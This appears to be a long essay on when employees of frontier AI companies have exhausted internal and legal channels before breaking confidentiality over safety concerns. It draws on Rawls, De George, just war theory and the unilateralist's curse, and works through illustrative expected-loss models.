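# When AI employees have exhausted internal and legal channels for safety concerns

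## The last-resort condition and the position of AI company staff

Most theories of civil disobedience and whistleblowing include a last-resort condition, under which a person may break a rule or a confidence only after trying the lawful and authorised means of putting the matter right, or after reasonably judging those means useless. Philosophers developed the condition for citizens who faced unjust laws and engineers who faced unsafe products. It is now also relevant to staff at companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An employee there may come to believe that a model, or a decision about one, endangers the public, perhaps because of evidence that outsiders cannot see and that the employee has promised to keep confidential. The difficulty is deciding how much the employee must try, inside the company and with the authorities, before breaking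 that promise.

### Civil disobedience, refusal and whistleblowing

The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience comes from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an excerpt from that book, defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or government policy. The person who commits it appeals to the majority's sense of justice, acts openly and with fair notice, and accepts the legal penalty. Rawls sees accepting the penalty partly as proof of sincerity, because it is hard to convince others, or even oneself, that breaking the law is conscientious. Protesters need not break the law they oppose. Someone who objects to a foreign policy, for instance, has no direct way to disobey it and might trespass instead.

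Rawls defines conscientious refusal as noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order. His examples include Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag and soldiers who reject a manifestly immoral command. Refusers are not trying to win over the majority, and they would rather the occasion never arose. They may act on religious or other principles that the majority does not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, which uses the term conscientious objection, adds that such conduct is not always illegal, since the law makes exemptions for objectors in the armed forces and in healthcare. An AI engineer who declines to work on a particular model is doing something similar, except that the order comes from an employer.

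Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, describes it as the intentional disclosure of suspected illegal or unethical conduct, and cites a stricter definition by Peter Jubb, which requires that the recipient be outside the organisation and that the information enter the public domain. A report to one's manager would not meet Jubb's definition. Under the broader definition in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), the report can go to someone inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority or to the public through the media, with the last raising the most ethical questions. The broader definition suits AI companies better, because most of what their staff can do about a danger begins with an internal report.

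Whistleblowing differs from the other two practices in that it gives people facts they lack. Americans who broke segregation laws, by contrast, had to persuade a majority that already knew about segregation. A whistleblower can therefore often act within the law, by taking the facts to someone entitled to hear them, whereas civil disobedience is illegal by definition.

The categories overlap. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, counts refusal to take part in wrongdoing as a form of whistleblowing, alongside reporting, testifying and leaking. Its list appears in Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists leaks under "uncivil disobedience", a term for principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. But it also reports that some scholars regard Edward Snowden's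 leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency as civil disobedience, because he later took responsibility for them and defended them in public. Under either label, the leaker still has to explain why lawful means would not work.

### The condition in Rawls and De George

Rawls states the last-resort condition in section 57 of *A Theory of Justice*, as the second of three conditions for civil disobedience. Dissenters must already have made the normal appeals to the political majority in good faith, and those appeals must have failed. For example, political parties may have proved indifferent, the legislature may have ignored attempts to repeal the law, or legal demonstrations may have had no success. The first condition limits civil disobedience to substantial and clear injustice, above all violations of equal basic liberty. The third concerns fairness among dissenters.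 If many minorities have equally good grounds for protest, they may have to coordinate so that their protests do not together damage a just constitution.

Rawls qualifies the last-resort condition in two ways. First, he does not require anyone to literally exhaust legal means, since a citizen can always repeat an appeal. It is enough that earlier attempts have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic", so that further attempts may reasonably seem fruitless. Second, he calls the condition a presumption, which extreme cases can override. If a legislature forbade the religion of a weak and defenceless minority, for example, nobody could expect that sect to begin with normal political procedures, and even civil disobedience might be too mild a reply.

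In the example given for the exception, the sect is itself the victim, and the majority to which it would have to appeal has already shown openly hostile aims. That hostility matters as much as the size of the wrong, so the example does not support a general licence to skip the normal appeals whenever the stakes are high. An AI employee who fears a catastrophe, but whose managers are merely busy or unconvinced, is in a different position from the sect.

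The business ethicist Richard De George wrote for employees. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations who want to go public about the safety of a product. It has five parts:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The workers have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. Having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels available within the corporation, including going to the board of directors.
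4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and that company policy is wrong.
5. They have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

According to De George, a worker who meets the first three conditions is morally permitted to go public, and one who meets all five is obliged to. Being permitted to speak therefore requires weaker evidence than being obliged to.

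Other versions of the list differ in important ways. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, makes the conditions for permission stricter by including documented evidence, but also more lenient by having the employee go to the board only "if necessary – and possible". TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course page for engineers, is looser and says it can be enough to use as many internal procedures as the danger to others and the worker's own safety make reasonable. The wording that Lee quotes could rule out going public altogether for a junior researcher with no access to the board, unless one reads "available" generously, while the Novakovic and TU Delft wordings would not.

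De George, unlike Rawls, uses the word "exhaust". All five of his steps are inside the company, so a worker could follow them and go to the newspapers without first going to a regulator. This is a serious omission for AI staff, who can now report to several public authorities.

### Why neither statement fits an AI employee

Rawls was writing about citizens of a nearly just democracy who address a majority about its laws. An AI employee's dispute is usually with a private firm. Voters did not decide to train the model, and elections, parties and petitions are not the usual way to change its release date. The last-resort condition can be adapted to this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later writers have extended civil disobedience to private targets, including banks, labs and universities. For an AI company, the normal appeals are to managers, directors and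 regulators instead of parties and legislatures.

A deeper mismatch is that Rawls preferred cases where the wrong is plain, such as the denial of the vote, which anyone can recognise without studying the effects of institutions. He advised against civil disobedience over most economic policy because judgements there rest on theoretical and speculative beliefs, a mass of statistics, and "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". This makes self-interest and prejudice difficult to rule out, and makes it harder still to convince others of one's good faith. Fears about what a new AI model might do look much more like disputes over economic policy than the denial of the vote, since a researcher may be right about such a danger and still have no way to show it to a fair-minded outsider.

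The feared harm may also be legal. A company may be able to train a larger model or cut short a round of safety tests without committing an offence, though California's SB 53, which has applied to the most capable models since January 2026, has narrowed this gap in the law. Unlike Rawls's citizens, who object to an existing law, the AI employee may be objecting to the absence of one, in which case an enforcement agency may have nothing to enforce.

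De George comes closer, since he considers an employee, a private firm and a danger to the public. But his model case is a defective product, and an engineer who knows that a part fails can point to the test results. An AI employee may be worried about a model that is not yet on sale, or that only the company uses, and about a kind of accident that has never happened. That makes it hard to get documented proof of the danger or strong evidence that publicity would prevent it. AI staff with a serious worry will probably be permitted to go public more often than obliged to under the wording that Lee quotes. Novakovic's wording makes documented evidence a condition of permission, so many of them would not even have permission to go public.

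The five conditions do not mention the employee's promise of confidentiality. Novakovic notes that companies have legitimate reasons to ask for this promise, such as protecting their products from competitors, and that an employee who discloses wrongdoing breaks both the promise and an expectation of loyalty to colleagues, some of whom may lose their jobs. But staying silent may breach the duty not to harm the public. Even an employee who is justified in breaking the promise may still owe something, perhaps an apology or some form of compensation. Delmas denies that a promise is binding regardless of its content, so a confidentiality agreement cannot settle the matter alone, though an employee who breaks one must still justify doing so.

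Delmas's own account concerns people who leak state secrets, but part of it also applies to AI employees. She holds that unlawful disclosure should generally come after lawful attempts, unless there are reasons to think those attempts would be useless, and that the discloser must take serious care to limit the resulting harm, for example by choosing recipients carefully and editing documents. The second requirement is especially important in AI because details of a model's security or dangerous abilities could help an attacker. Delmas considers leaks presumptively wrong because they interfere with an allocation of power that a democratic public has settled. This reason applies less well to AI employees, since a private company cannot claim that democratic authority for its trade secrets, though classified government work inside the company would be different. The AI employee instead has to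 justify the broken promise, the harm to colleagues and any other harm that the disclosure causes.

### Four acts and what each one breaches

An employee whose concern has gone unanswered has at least four options, though discussions of these cases often treat silence and leaking as the only ones. The options differ considerably in which rules or commitments each would break.

A report is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Such a report breaks no binding rule and at most strains loyalty. The last-resort condition hardly applies to it, since protected reports are among the steps a person should try before doing anything more drastic.

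Resigning and criticizing the company publicly is somewhat more of a breach. An employee is normally free to leave, and a former employee can argue in general terms that the company is reckless without revealing anything confidential. But the criticism strains loyalty, hurts colleagues, and can break any further promise the person made about what former staff may say.

Refusing work goes further in one respect, because the employee stays in the job but declines an instruction that the employer normally has the right to give. The employer knows about the refusal and can respond to it.

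Unauthorised disclosure means passing on confidential information without the employer's permission or the law's protection. It breaches more obligations than any other option, since it breaks an explicit promise and possibly the law. It may also be covert, and nobody can reverse it once the information is out. *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech* argues that leaking outside an organisation will normally further no public interest, and that people should resort to it only where problems have not been resolved internally.

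A greater breach should require more prior effort, partly because the untried routes might work and make the breach unnecessary. The employee might also be mistaken. A manager or a safety team may know of a test result or a safeguard that the employee has not seen. Raising the concern internally does little harm and brings out such information before a public accusation does damage.

A small calculation makes the first reason more exact. Let *p* be the chance that an untried route removes the danger, *d* the cost of the delay while the employee tries it, and *c* the cost of the breach. Breaching at once costs *c*. Trying the route first costs *d*, plus *c* in the fraction 1 − *p* of cases where the route fails. Trying first is therefore better when

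*d* + (1 − *p*)*c* < *c*, which simplifies to *pc* > *d*.

If the delay does 1 unit of harm and the breach does 2, the route is worth trying only if its chance of success is above one half. If the breach does 20, a chance above one in twenty is enough. So a person considering a grave breach must first try even fairly unpromising routes, which they could skip before a slight one. Nobody can measure these quantities in a real case. The calculation also assumes that a later breach would work as well as an early one, and it leaves out retaliation against the employee unless that is added to *d*, the harm from delay. Still, it explains both the rule and its exceptions, since the duty to try a route lapses when delay would be very harmful or the route is almost certain to fail.

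Refusal does not fully fit this ranking, because it is a greater breach than resignation but can require less waiting. Rawls observes that the requirement to take other steps first often does not apply in clear cases of legitimate refusal: a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil command while appealing to a higher authority. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that making people comply while they pursue legal avenues may force them to compromise their integrity. In such cases, the harm from delay discussed above includes doing the wrong oneself.

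This helps an AI employee who is told to do work they believe is seriously wrong in itself. It helps much less when someone distrusts the company's general direction but has been asked to fix a billing system. The engineer can also usually leave, while the soldier usually cannot.

### The routes open to staff

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff published by the research organisation METR, describes most of the routes in the table below. The route through the board comes from De George. Some routes are open only to certain staff or for certain kinds of concern.

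| Route | Position | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or other superior | Inside the company | A person with authority over the employee |
| Colleague with relevant authority | Inside the company | Someone able to investigate or correct the problem |
| Anonymous reporting process | Inside the company | A process that SB 53 requires of large developers |
| Board of directors | Top of the company | The last internal step in De George's list |
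| California Attorney General | State government | A recipient of reports under SB 53 |
| Federal authorities | US government | Also recipients of reports under SB 53 |
| European AI Office | European Union | Takes reports through an online whistleblower tool |

Lawyers are not in the table because they have no power over the model or the company. Kodama and Chen nonetheless suggest consulting one before using an internal route as well as before going to an outside authority, since advice at that stage can help ensure that the law protects the report.

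## What it takes to have exhausted a channel

A person has exhausted a channel after using it in good faith without getting an adequate answer, or after reasonably judging it not worth using. This definition leaves open how many attempts good faith requires and what makes an answer adequate. Just war theory, the part of ethics that deals with when a state may go to war, also has a last-resort condition, and its meaning has long been debated. *The Condition of Last Resort* describes the condition as widely accepted in that field, but says that whether it is defensible depends on how it is interpreted and on the moral reason behind it. These arguments apply to AI companies only by analogy, because breaking a confidentiality agreement, unlike going to war, doesn't usually kill people.

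### Three readings of the condition

Suppose an engineer believes her company ran a safety test on the wrong version of a model. The test checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company is about to release a newer version that, as far as she knows, nobody has tested. She has told her manager, who has not replied.

On a strict reading of exhaustion, the engineer must try every channel in order before she breaks a confidence. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, calls the military equivalent "strict last resort", under which a state must attempt every peaceful option before it fights. The strict reading is easy to apply, since anyone can compare a list of channels with a record of what she did. It also makes it harder for her to skip a tedious step by persuading herself that it would be pointless. But it requires her to use channels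 that cannot help. Aloyo's example is sanctions against Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, which were unlikely to end the civil war by themselves in the short or medium term. Strict last resort would have required trying them anyway, delaying other measures that might have saved lives.

The strict reading also doesn't guarantee real effort. Aloyo imagines a state that goes from diplomacy to targeted sanctions to comprehensive sanctions within a few hours, and objects that most policies need time to work. The engineer could similarly email every possible recipient on Friday and call a newspaper on Monday.

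On a good-faith reading, the engineer does not have to try every channel, but she does have to make a serious attempt at the main ones. These would be the people with authority over the release, someone senior who does not answer to them, and a public authority that can receive her report. Good faith means she describes the problem precisely enough for someone to check it, supplies what evidence she can, allows time for a reply and answers questions. This is close to Rawls's condition that dissenters first make the normal appeals in good faith. The weakness of this reading is that a main channel may be hopeless while a minor one is promising. If a scientist in another department has stopped similar releases before, the engineer should probably go to him, even if he is not a main channel.

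On a reasonable-prospect reading, the engineer has reached the last resort when no remaining channel has a reasonable prospect of success. Aloyo's version for war, "reasonable chance last resort", requires giving adequate time to every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of working, but not to others. He distinguishes it from "necessity last resort", under which war must be the only way to achieve a just aim. Taken literally, that would permit war only if every alternative had no chance at all, and Aloyo points out how hard this would be to know. The engineer likewise could not know that reporting to a regulator had no chance at all of working.

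The readings lead to different conclusions about the same record. Suppose the engineer also writes to the head of safety, who replies that the release date is fixed, and she then goes to a journalist without contacting the board or a regulator. She fails the strict reading. She probably fails the good-faith reading too, because she didn't contact the public authorities. Whether she meets the reasonable-prospect reading depends on whether the board or a regulator could have acted in time, which is much less likely if the release was due the next morning than in two months.

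The reasonable-prospect reading is the most defensible of these, because it makes the duty to try a channel depend on what the channel might achieve. It is also the easiest to abuse, because the person who wants to go public also estimates the prospects. The good-faith reading helps prevent this, because a serious attempt is usually the best evidence of a channel's prospects. Someone who skips a main channel should therefore have a specific reason, such as the same official's refusal to act on an identical report.

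### Whether anyone can reach the last resort

The American political theorist Michael Walzer, a critic of the idea of a last resort, opposed the American invasion of Iraq in *So, is this a just war?* (2003), but he also complained that France had used the idea as an excuse for postponing force indefinitely. "There is always something else to do before doing what comes last," he wrote. A company could exploit the same fact. Managers can keep offering the engineer another meeting or internal review, perhaps sincerely each time, until the release date has passed.

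Walzer argued instead that force should be timely and proportional. He said UN inspectors had returned to Iraq only because of a credible American threat, so force had been part of containing Iraq from the beginning rather than a final stage. A protected report to a regulator could play a similar role in an AI dispute. The engineer does not have to save it for last, and managers may take her internal complaint more seriously if they know she can also go to the regulator.

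Two years earlier, in *Excusing Terror* (The American Prospect, 2001), Walzer had made nearly the opposite complaint. He rejected the excuse that terrorists act only after every legitimate method has failed. Reaching the last resort means trying many things, and trying them more than once, because "Politics is an art of repetition." He asked what exactly the terrorists had tried, and doubted that anyone could produce a plausible list. It is fair to ask the engineer for a similar list. If she says she tried everything, she should be able to say what she tried, when, and with whom. Walzer also thinks that people with no alternative to terrorism should do nothing at all, but that is not a sensible rule for whistleblowers.

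These two complaints leave open when another attempt is worth making. It seems reasonable to require one only if something relevant has changed, such as the evidence, the recipient or the company's plans. Repetition works in politics partly because circumstances change between attempts, for instance when a movement gains supporters or an election brings in new legislators. That is much less true of sending the same memo to the same manager a fourth time.

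According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls also counts other people's past attempts as evidence that the majority will not change its position. If three colleagues have already taken the engineer's evidence to a director without result, she can rely on their experience. That does not hold if they raised a vaguer worry or a different problem.

### Objections to the condition itself

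The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the legal philosopher Joseph Raz with a stricter position than Rawls's, that citizens of a liberal democracy should express their grievances through its legal channels, though Raz grants that individual acts of disobedience can be justified. The reply, which goes back to Rawls, is that people in power often oppose the causes that minorities defend, so legal channels may not work well for those causes. This reply is stronger inside a company, where staff do not elect the directors and the people deciding on a release may profit from it. Raz's argument for using legal channels is stronger for public authorities, because they answer to an elected government. The engineer therefore has less excuse for skipping a regulator than for skipping one more internal appeal.

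Other philosophers doubt that people have a general moral duty to obey the law, and that duty is one of the reasons for a last-resort condition. According to the encyclopedia, these philosophers include Kimberley Brownlee and Robin Celikates. If disobedience is not wrong by default, a protester has less to justify and arguably less need to show that nothing else would have worked. In work later than her article on government whistleblowing, Delmas argues that the usual grounds for the duty, such as fairness, can also require people to resist injustice, sometimes by uncivil means. Celikates also values civil disobedience in itself, as a form of democratic empowerment, which suggests that it need not wait until everything else has failed.

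But the engineer at an AI company would have reasons to try other routes first even if she had no duty to obey the law. She has made a promise, her disclosure could do harm, and she may be mistaken.

Aloyo makes a different objection, that last resort can favour the more harmful option, and he wants to remove it from just war theory. In one of his hypothetical cases, war and sanctions have the same chance of success, but the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. The strict, necessity and reasonable-chance versions of last resort would all require the sanctions because sanctions are not violent. In another case, negotiations have a reasonable chance of ending the Rwandan genocide but would take two weeks, and armed intervention would kill half as many people as the killers would murder during the talks. Aloyo thinks intervention would be right even though nobody had exhausted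 the negotiations.

He accepts that a fourth version, "reasonable last resort", avoids these results by comparing how much harm each option does. But he objects that it repeats what proportionality already requires. An act's expected good must outweigh its harm, and people must choose the least harmful acceptable option. The philosopher Thomas Hurka makes a related simplification in *Proportionality and Necessity*, treating last resort as a condition of necessity and including the hope of success within proportionality, since a war with little chance of achieving anything does harm out of proportion to its expected benefits.

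Aloyo is right that the engineer should not prefer a channel merely because her employer has authorised it. A two-month inquiry would finish too late to affect a release next week, and an internal report could do harm if it led someone to delete the test records. But a separate last-resort condition is still useful. Aloyo says that decision-makers facing uncertainty should estimate the harms and the chances of success as accurately as possible. An employee acting alone often cannot do this without the information that an internal report brings out, so the condition improves the estimate that a judgement of proportionality depends on.

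### Being ignored and being turned down

The engineer's manager might never reply to her report, or he might refuse without giving a reason. He might agree with her but say he can't change the date. Or he might tell her that another team tested the new version last week, and send her the results.

If he never replies, she has learned almost nothing about whether she is right. After a reasonable time, and perhaps a reminder, she can treat the channel as exhausted. A refusal without reasons is only slightly more informative, and she should ask for the reasons before counting it as a failure. If he agrees with her, her concern has some support and she has a good reason to take it higher. If he sends the test results, that is an adequate answer, even if it isn't the one she wanted. Unless she can say what is wrong with them, she has no basis for claiming that the channel failed.

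People who lose an argument can easily feel that nobody listened. A passage in the Gifford Lectures, a long-running series of talks at Scottish universities, gives an extreme example. Someone who believes that abortion is murder may see the electorate's steady refusal to ban it as proof that firebombing a clinic is a justified last resort, even though that person had access to the normal democratic channels and was unable to persuade a majority. An AI whistleblower is unlikely to consider anything nearly as violent, but could make the same mistake by counting every reviewer who disagreed as another channel that had failed.

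Rawls does not distinguish a majority that never paid attention from one that listened and refused. His phrase "immovable or apathetic" covers both. He had clear injustices in mind, and in those cases either response suggests a fault in the majority. When the dispute is about an untested model, a refusal may instead mean that the employee's forecast is flawed.

A reviewer who gives reasons for rejecting a report may have misread the evidence, or may have a bonus that depends on the release. The sensible next step is usually for the engineer to answer those reasons and take both the report and the rejection to someone more independent. If that person finds the same flaw in the evidence as the first reviewer did, the engineer should be much less confident. Sometimes the second reviewer accepts all the facts and still wants to go ahead with the release because a delay would be expensive. The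 disagreement is then about how much risk the company may impose on the public, and the company's technical knowledge gives it no special authority on that question.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some acts can go ahead if just one member of a group decides on them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that harmful acts of this kind will happen too often, even if everyone in the group wants only the common good. In one of their invented examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most think it too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

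Each person's estimate of how much good the act would do contains some error. If anyone can act alone, whether the act happens depends on the most favourable estimate in the group rather than the average. When the act is in fact harmful, the person who goes ahead is therefore likely to be the one who most overestimated its benefit.

Let *e* be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful act to be beneficial. If *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

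1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ.

In one of the paper's cases, the errors follow a normal distribution and the act's true value is one standard deviation below zero. A single person then mistakenly acts about 16% of the time. The formula gives a chance of about 50% that at least one person acts in a group of four, 58% in a group of five and 97% in a group of twenty.

A large AI company may have dozens of staff who could each leak the same test result. If all but one of them think a leak would do more harm than good, the one who disagrees can still leak it. She may think she is braver than the others, but she could equally have made the largest error in judging the leak's effects. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, does no damage when the leak really would be beneficial, since only one person needs to recognize that, but she does not know in advance whether hers is such a case.

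Someone who understands the problem can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person ask what the act would be worth if theirs were the most favourable estimate in the group. Their example assumes that harmful and beneficial acts are equally common and that people's errors are about as large as the real differences between acts. If only one person can act, that person could go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, also objects to treating the curse as applying to all agents as such.

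Few people could do this calculation about a real disclosure, so Bostrom and colleagues propose a more general "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They can do so by sharing their evidence, deferring to laws or customs, or holding a vote, which may be imaginary if a real one is impossible. Conforming does not require anyone to change their mind, and the paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Bostrom and colleagues admit that sharing evidence is difficult when disclosure is itself the act in dispute. Inside a company, however, the engineer can talk to colleagues who already know about the test without disclosing anything to an outsider.

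A reasoned rejection from such a colleague is evidence, and its strength depends on how often that colleague rejects correct concerns. Suppose the engineer is initially 50% confident in her concern, and a competent reviewer would reject 80% of mistaken concerns but only 30% of correct ones. After a rejection, her confidence should fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%. If the reviewer would reject 90% of both kinds, her confidence should stay at 50%. She therefore learns little from a captured channel's rejection. Several rejections can also provide little more evidence than one if all the reviewers relied on the same faulty memo.

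There are serious objections to conformity. Bostrom and colleagues accept that deferring to existing institutions may sometimes mean deferring to biased ones. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his peers with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would not serve the common good, so if he had followed an imaginary vote among them, he would have stayed silent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, emphasizes the paper's admission that conformity might not have improved the historical record.

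The paper gives several replies. People may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget those that did not. The imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. In the past, other pressures may have made people so deferential that the curse brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

That last reply weakens the case for conformity in AI companies. Staff who could lose their jobs already have a strong reason to keep quiet, and if fear is silencing people with well-founded concerns, telling the few still willing to speak to conform will make things worse. The curse gives the engineer a good reason to consult informed colleagues and take their arguments seriously, but much less reason to give weight to how many people have said nothing.

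### A worked model

A simple model can weigh the benefits of trying a channel first against the harm from delay. All the numbers are invented. The letters *c* and *d* have different meanings here than in the shorter calculation about costs and delay.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Harm if the danger is real and nobody prevents it | 100 |
| *B* | Cost of the breach | 20 |
| *q* | Chance that a breach prevents the harm | 0.3 |
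| *c* | Chance that the concern is right | 0.5 |
| *s* | Chance that no harm occurs while the employee waits | varies |
| *p* | Chance that the channel fixes a real problem | varies |
| *d* | Chance that the channel exposes a mistaken concern | varies |

An employee who breaches at once always pays *B*. If the concern is right, the harm still follows whenever the breach fails to prevent it. Her expected loss is

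*B* + *c*(1 − *q*)*L* = 20 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 55.

If she tries the channel first, and breaches only when it neither fixes the problem nor shows her that she is wrong, her expected loss is

*c*[(1 − *s*)*L* + *s*(1 − *p*)(*B* + (1 − *q*)*L*)] + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)*B*.

The part multiplied by *c* covers the cases where she is right. The harm may occur while she waits, or the channel may fail and leave her with the same breach as before. The last term covers the cases where she is wrong and the channel does not reveal it, so she commits a needless breach.

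A working channel might have *s* = 0.98, *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5. It works quickly, fixing only a tenth of real problems but exposing half of all mistakes. A nearly useless one might have *s* = 0.729, *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.05. That *s* would fit a three-month wait with a 10% risk of harm each month. The table also shows the loss from saying nothing, *cL*, and the results for an employee who is 80% confident.

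| What the employee does | Loss if *c* = 0.5 | Loss if *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Breaches at once | 55.0 | 76.0 |
| Tries a working channel first | 45.7 | 67.1 |
| Tries a nearly useless channel first | 55.5 | 77.4 |
| Tries the same channel with *d* raised to 0.5 | 51.0 | 75.6 |

The working channel is clearly worth trying before a breach, while the nearly useless one falls just short. The channel in the last row also fixes only one real problem in a hundred and takes three months, but it is worth using before a breach because the employee may learn from it that she is mistaken. Such a channel could be a colleague who has no say over the release but knows exactly how the company ran the test. The reasonable-prospect reading therefore has to count the prospect of correction as well as the prospect of a remedy, which an employee overlooks if she calls a channel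 useless because it "would never have stopped the release".

Meeting the last-resort condition does not show that a breach is worthwhile, because the condition is about the order in which someone tries things. In the top row of the table, where confidence is 50%, breaching at once is worse than saying nothing, because the breach costs 20 and reduces the expected harm by only *cqL*, or 15. With these numbers, a breach is better than silence only when *c* is above two-thirds.

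Using a channel can also strengthen the employee's case, because a working channel would expose half of all mistaken concerns. If it has neither fixed the problem nor found a mistake, and no harm has occurred in the meantime, an employee who began 50% confident should now be about 64% confident, and one who began at 80% should be at about 88%.

Rearranging the formulas shows what the decision depends on. Trying the channel first is better than an immediate breach when

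*csp*(*B* + (1 − *q*)*L*) + (1 − *c*)*dB* > *c*(1 − *s*)(*qL* − *B*).

The left side is the value of a possible remedy plus the value of a possible correction. The right side is the loss from delay, which is small in this example because a breach would probably fail. If *q* were 0.9, the loss at 50% confidence would be 25 for an immediate breach and about 29.4 for first trying the slow channel that is good at exposing mistakes. Someone with a quick and reliable way to prevent a disaster therefore has less reason to wait than someone whose disclosure would probably change nothing.

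### What the model leaves out

In the model, a broken promise is a loss like any other. Many people think a promise also limits which losses one may weigh, so a slightly lower expected loss would not justify breaking it. The model also leaves out fairness. Colleagues arguably deserve a chance to answer an accusation of recklessness before it is made public, even if their answer would change nothing.

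Like the shorter calculation, the model leaves out retaliation. A manager who receives a report might cut off the employee's access to the evidence, which would make a later breach less likely to work. But a well-documented internal complaint might make a later disclosure more credible. Adding either effect could change the result in a close case.

Real disclosures can also succeed in part, but in the model only complete prevention counts as success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends some civil disobedience on the ground that even a temporary reprieve helps, such as when tree-huggers delay a logging scheme. A disclosure that delays a release by a month could give others time to run the missing test.

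The most doubtful number is *c*, because it comes from the person whose judgement is in question. The unilateralist's curse suggests that people ready to act alone tend to set *c* too high. No formula can correct this unless someone else examines their evidence.

### Questions for judging a record

The following questions apply to what any employee did before a disclosure. The employee can ask them before disclosing, and an outsider can ask them afterwards, using only what the employee could have known at the time.

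1. Did the employee state a specific concern, with enough evidence for the recipient to check it?
2. Which channels could this employee really have used, and which of them did the employee or a colleague try with the same concern?
3. Did the report reach someone who could fix the problem or test the claim, and did that person have a reasonable time to respond, given how soon the harm might occur?
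4. Was the response silence, an unexplained refusal, agreement without action, or a rejection with reasons?
5. If someone gave reasons, did the employee answer them, reconsider, and seek a more independent opinion?
6. For each channel that the employee skipped, what evidence suggested that it could neither fix the problem nor expose a mistake in time?
7. Was the effort beforehand in proportion to the breach, with more attempts before an unauthorised disclosure than before a resignation?

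## Raising a safety concern with managers and internal hotlines

A company can't fairly be accused of ignoring a concern unless it received one it could have answered. The natural order at an AI company is to go first to the line manager, then to whoever leads safety or alignment work on the model, then to the legal or compliance office, and finally to an anonymous hotline. Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns internally first. *AI Companies*, a comparison by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, cites a 2021 report on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. Three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to deal with the matter within their organisation.

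### Why companies want to hear first

In its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that safety concerns are often best discussed through normal business channels, such as research and launch discussions, because evaluating them can be "a high context endeavor". This reasoning is persuasive for an engineer who thinks her company tested the wrong version of a model. A colleague who ran the test could look up the version number in a few minutes. An outside official would have to learn what the test measures and why the difference between versions matters, and then ask the company for the same record. If the release is two weeks away, her manager may also be able to get the missing test run in time, which few outsiders could do.

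In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, Ganz and Koch (2026) agree that people outside AI companies rarely understand the technology or the culture. They see this as a reason to protect employees who report problems, since regulators are unlikely to spot those problems on their own.

Companies also want to protect sensitive information. On the page announcing its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. It prohibits revealing them except in protected disclosures, partly because of the technology's importance to US national security. The engineer's evidence might include a model's answers to questions about making a pathogen. People inside the company who need to see those answers probably have access already. The sensitivity of the evidence is a strong reason not to publish it, but a weaker reason to keep it from a public authority.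 OpenAI tells staff that they can always report to an outside authority without notifying the company first.

Evidence from other industries offers some support for internal reporting. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and a firm can avoid fines without fixing a danger that breaks no law.

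Reporting internally can also be risky for the employee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't measure how likely retaliation is, because if most people report internally first, they will make up most of the cases even if internal reporting is no riskier than the alternatives. AIWI, like Kodama and Chen, recommends seeing a lawyer before reporting.

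### A report that someone can answer

Suppose the engineer writes to her manager, "I'm worried that we're rushing this release and that the biosecurity testing isn't good enough." He can reply that the company takes biosecurity very seriously, and neither of them will have learned anything. She would do better to write something like this:

> The weapons test on 3 March used the 24 February version of the model. We trained the model further after that, and we plan to release the newer version on 20 March. I can't find a test of the newer version. Has anyone run one? If not, who decided that the old result was enough, and why? I think we should run the test before the release.

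The manager can check every statement in this message. The engineer writes that she can't find a test instead of claiming there wasn't one, which separates what she knows from what she suspects. She also gives the date by which an answer would be useful and names the action she wants.

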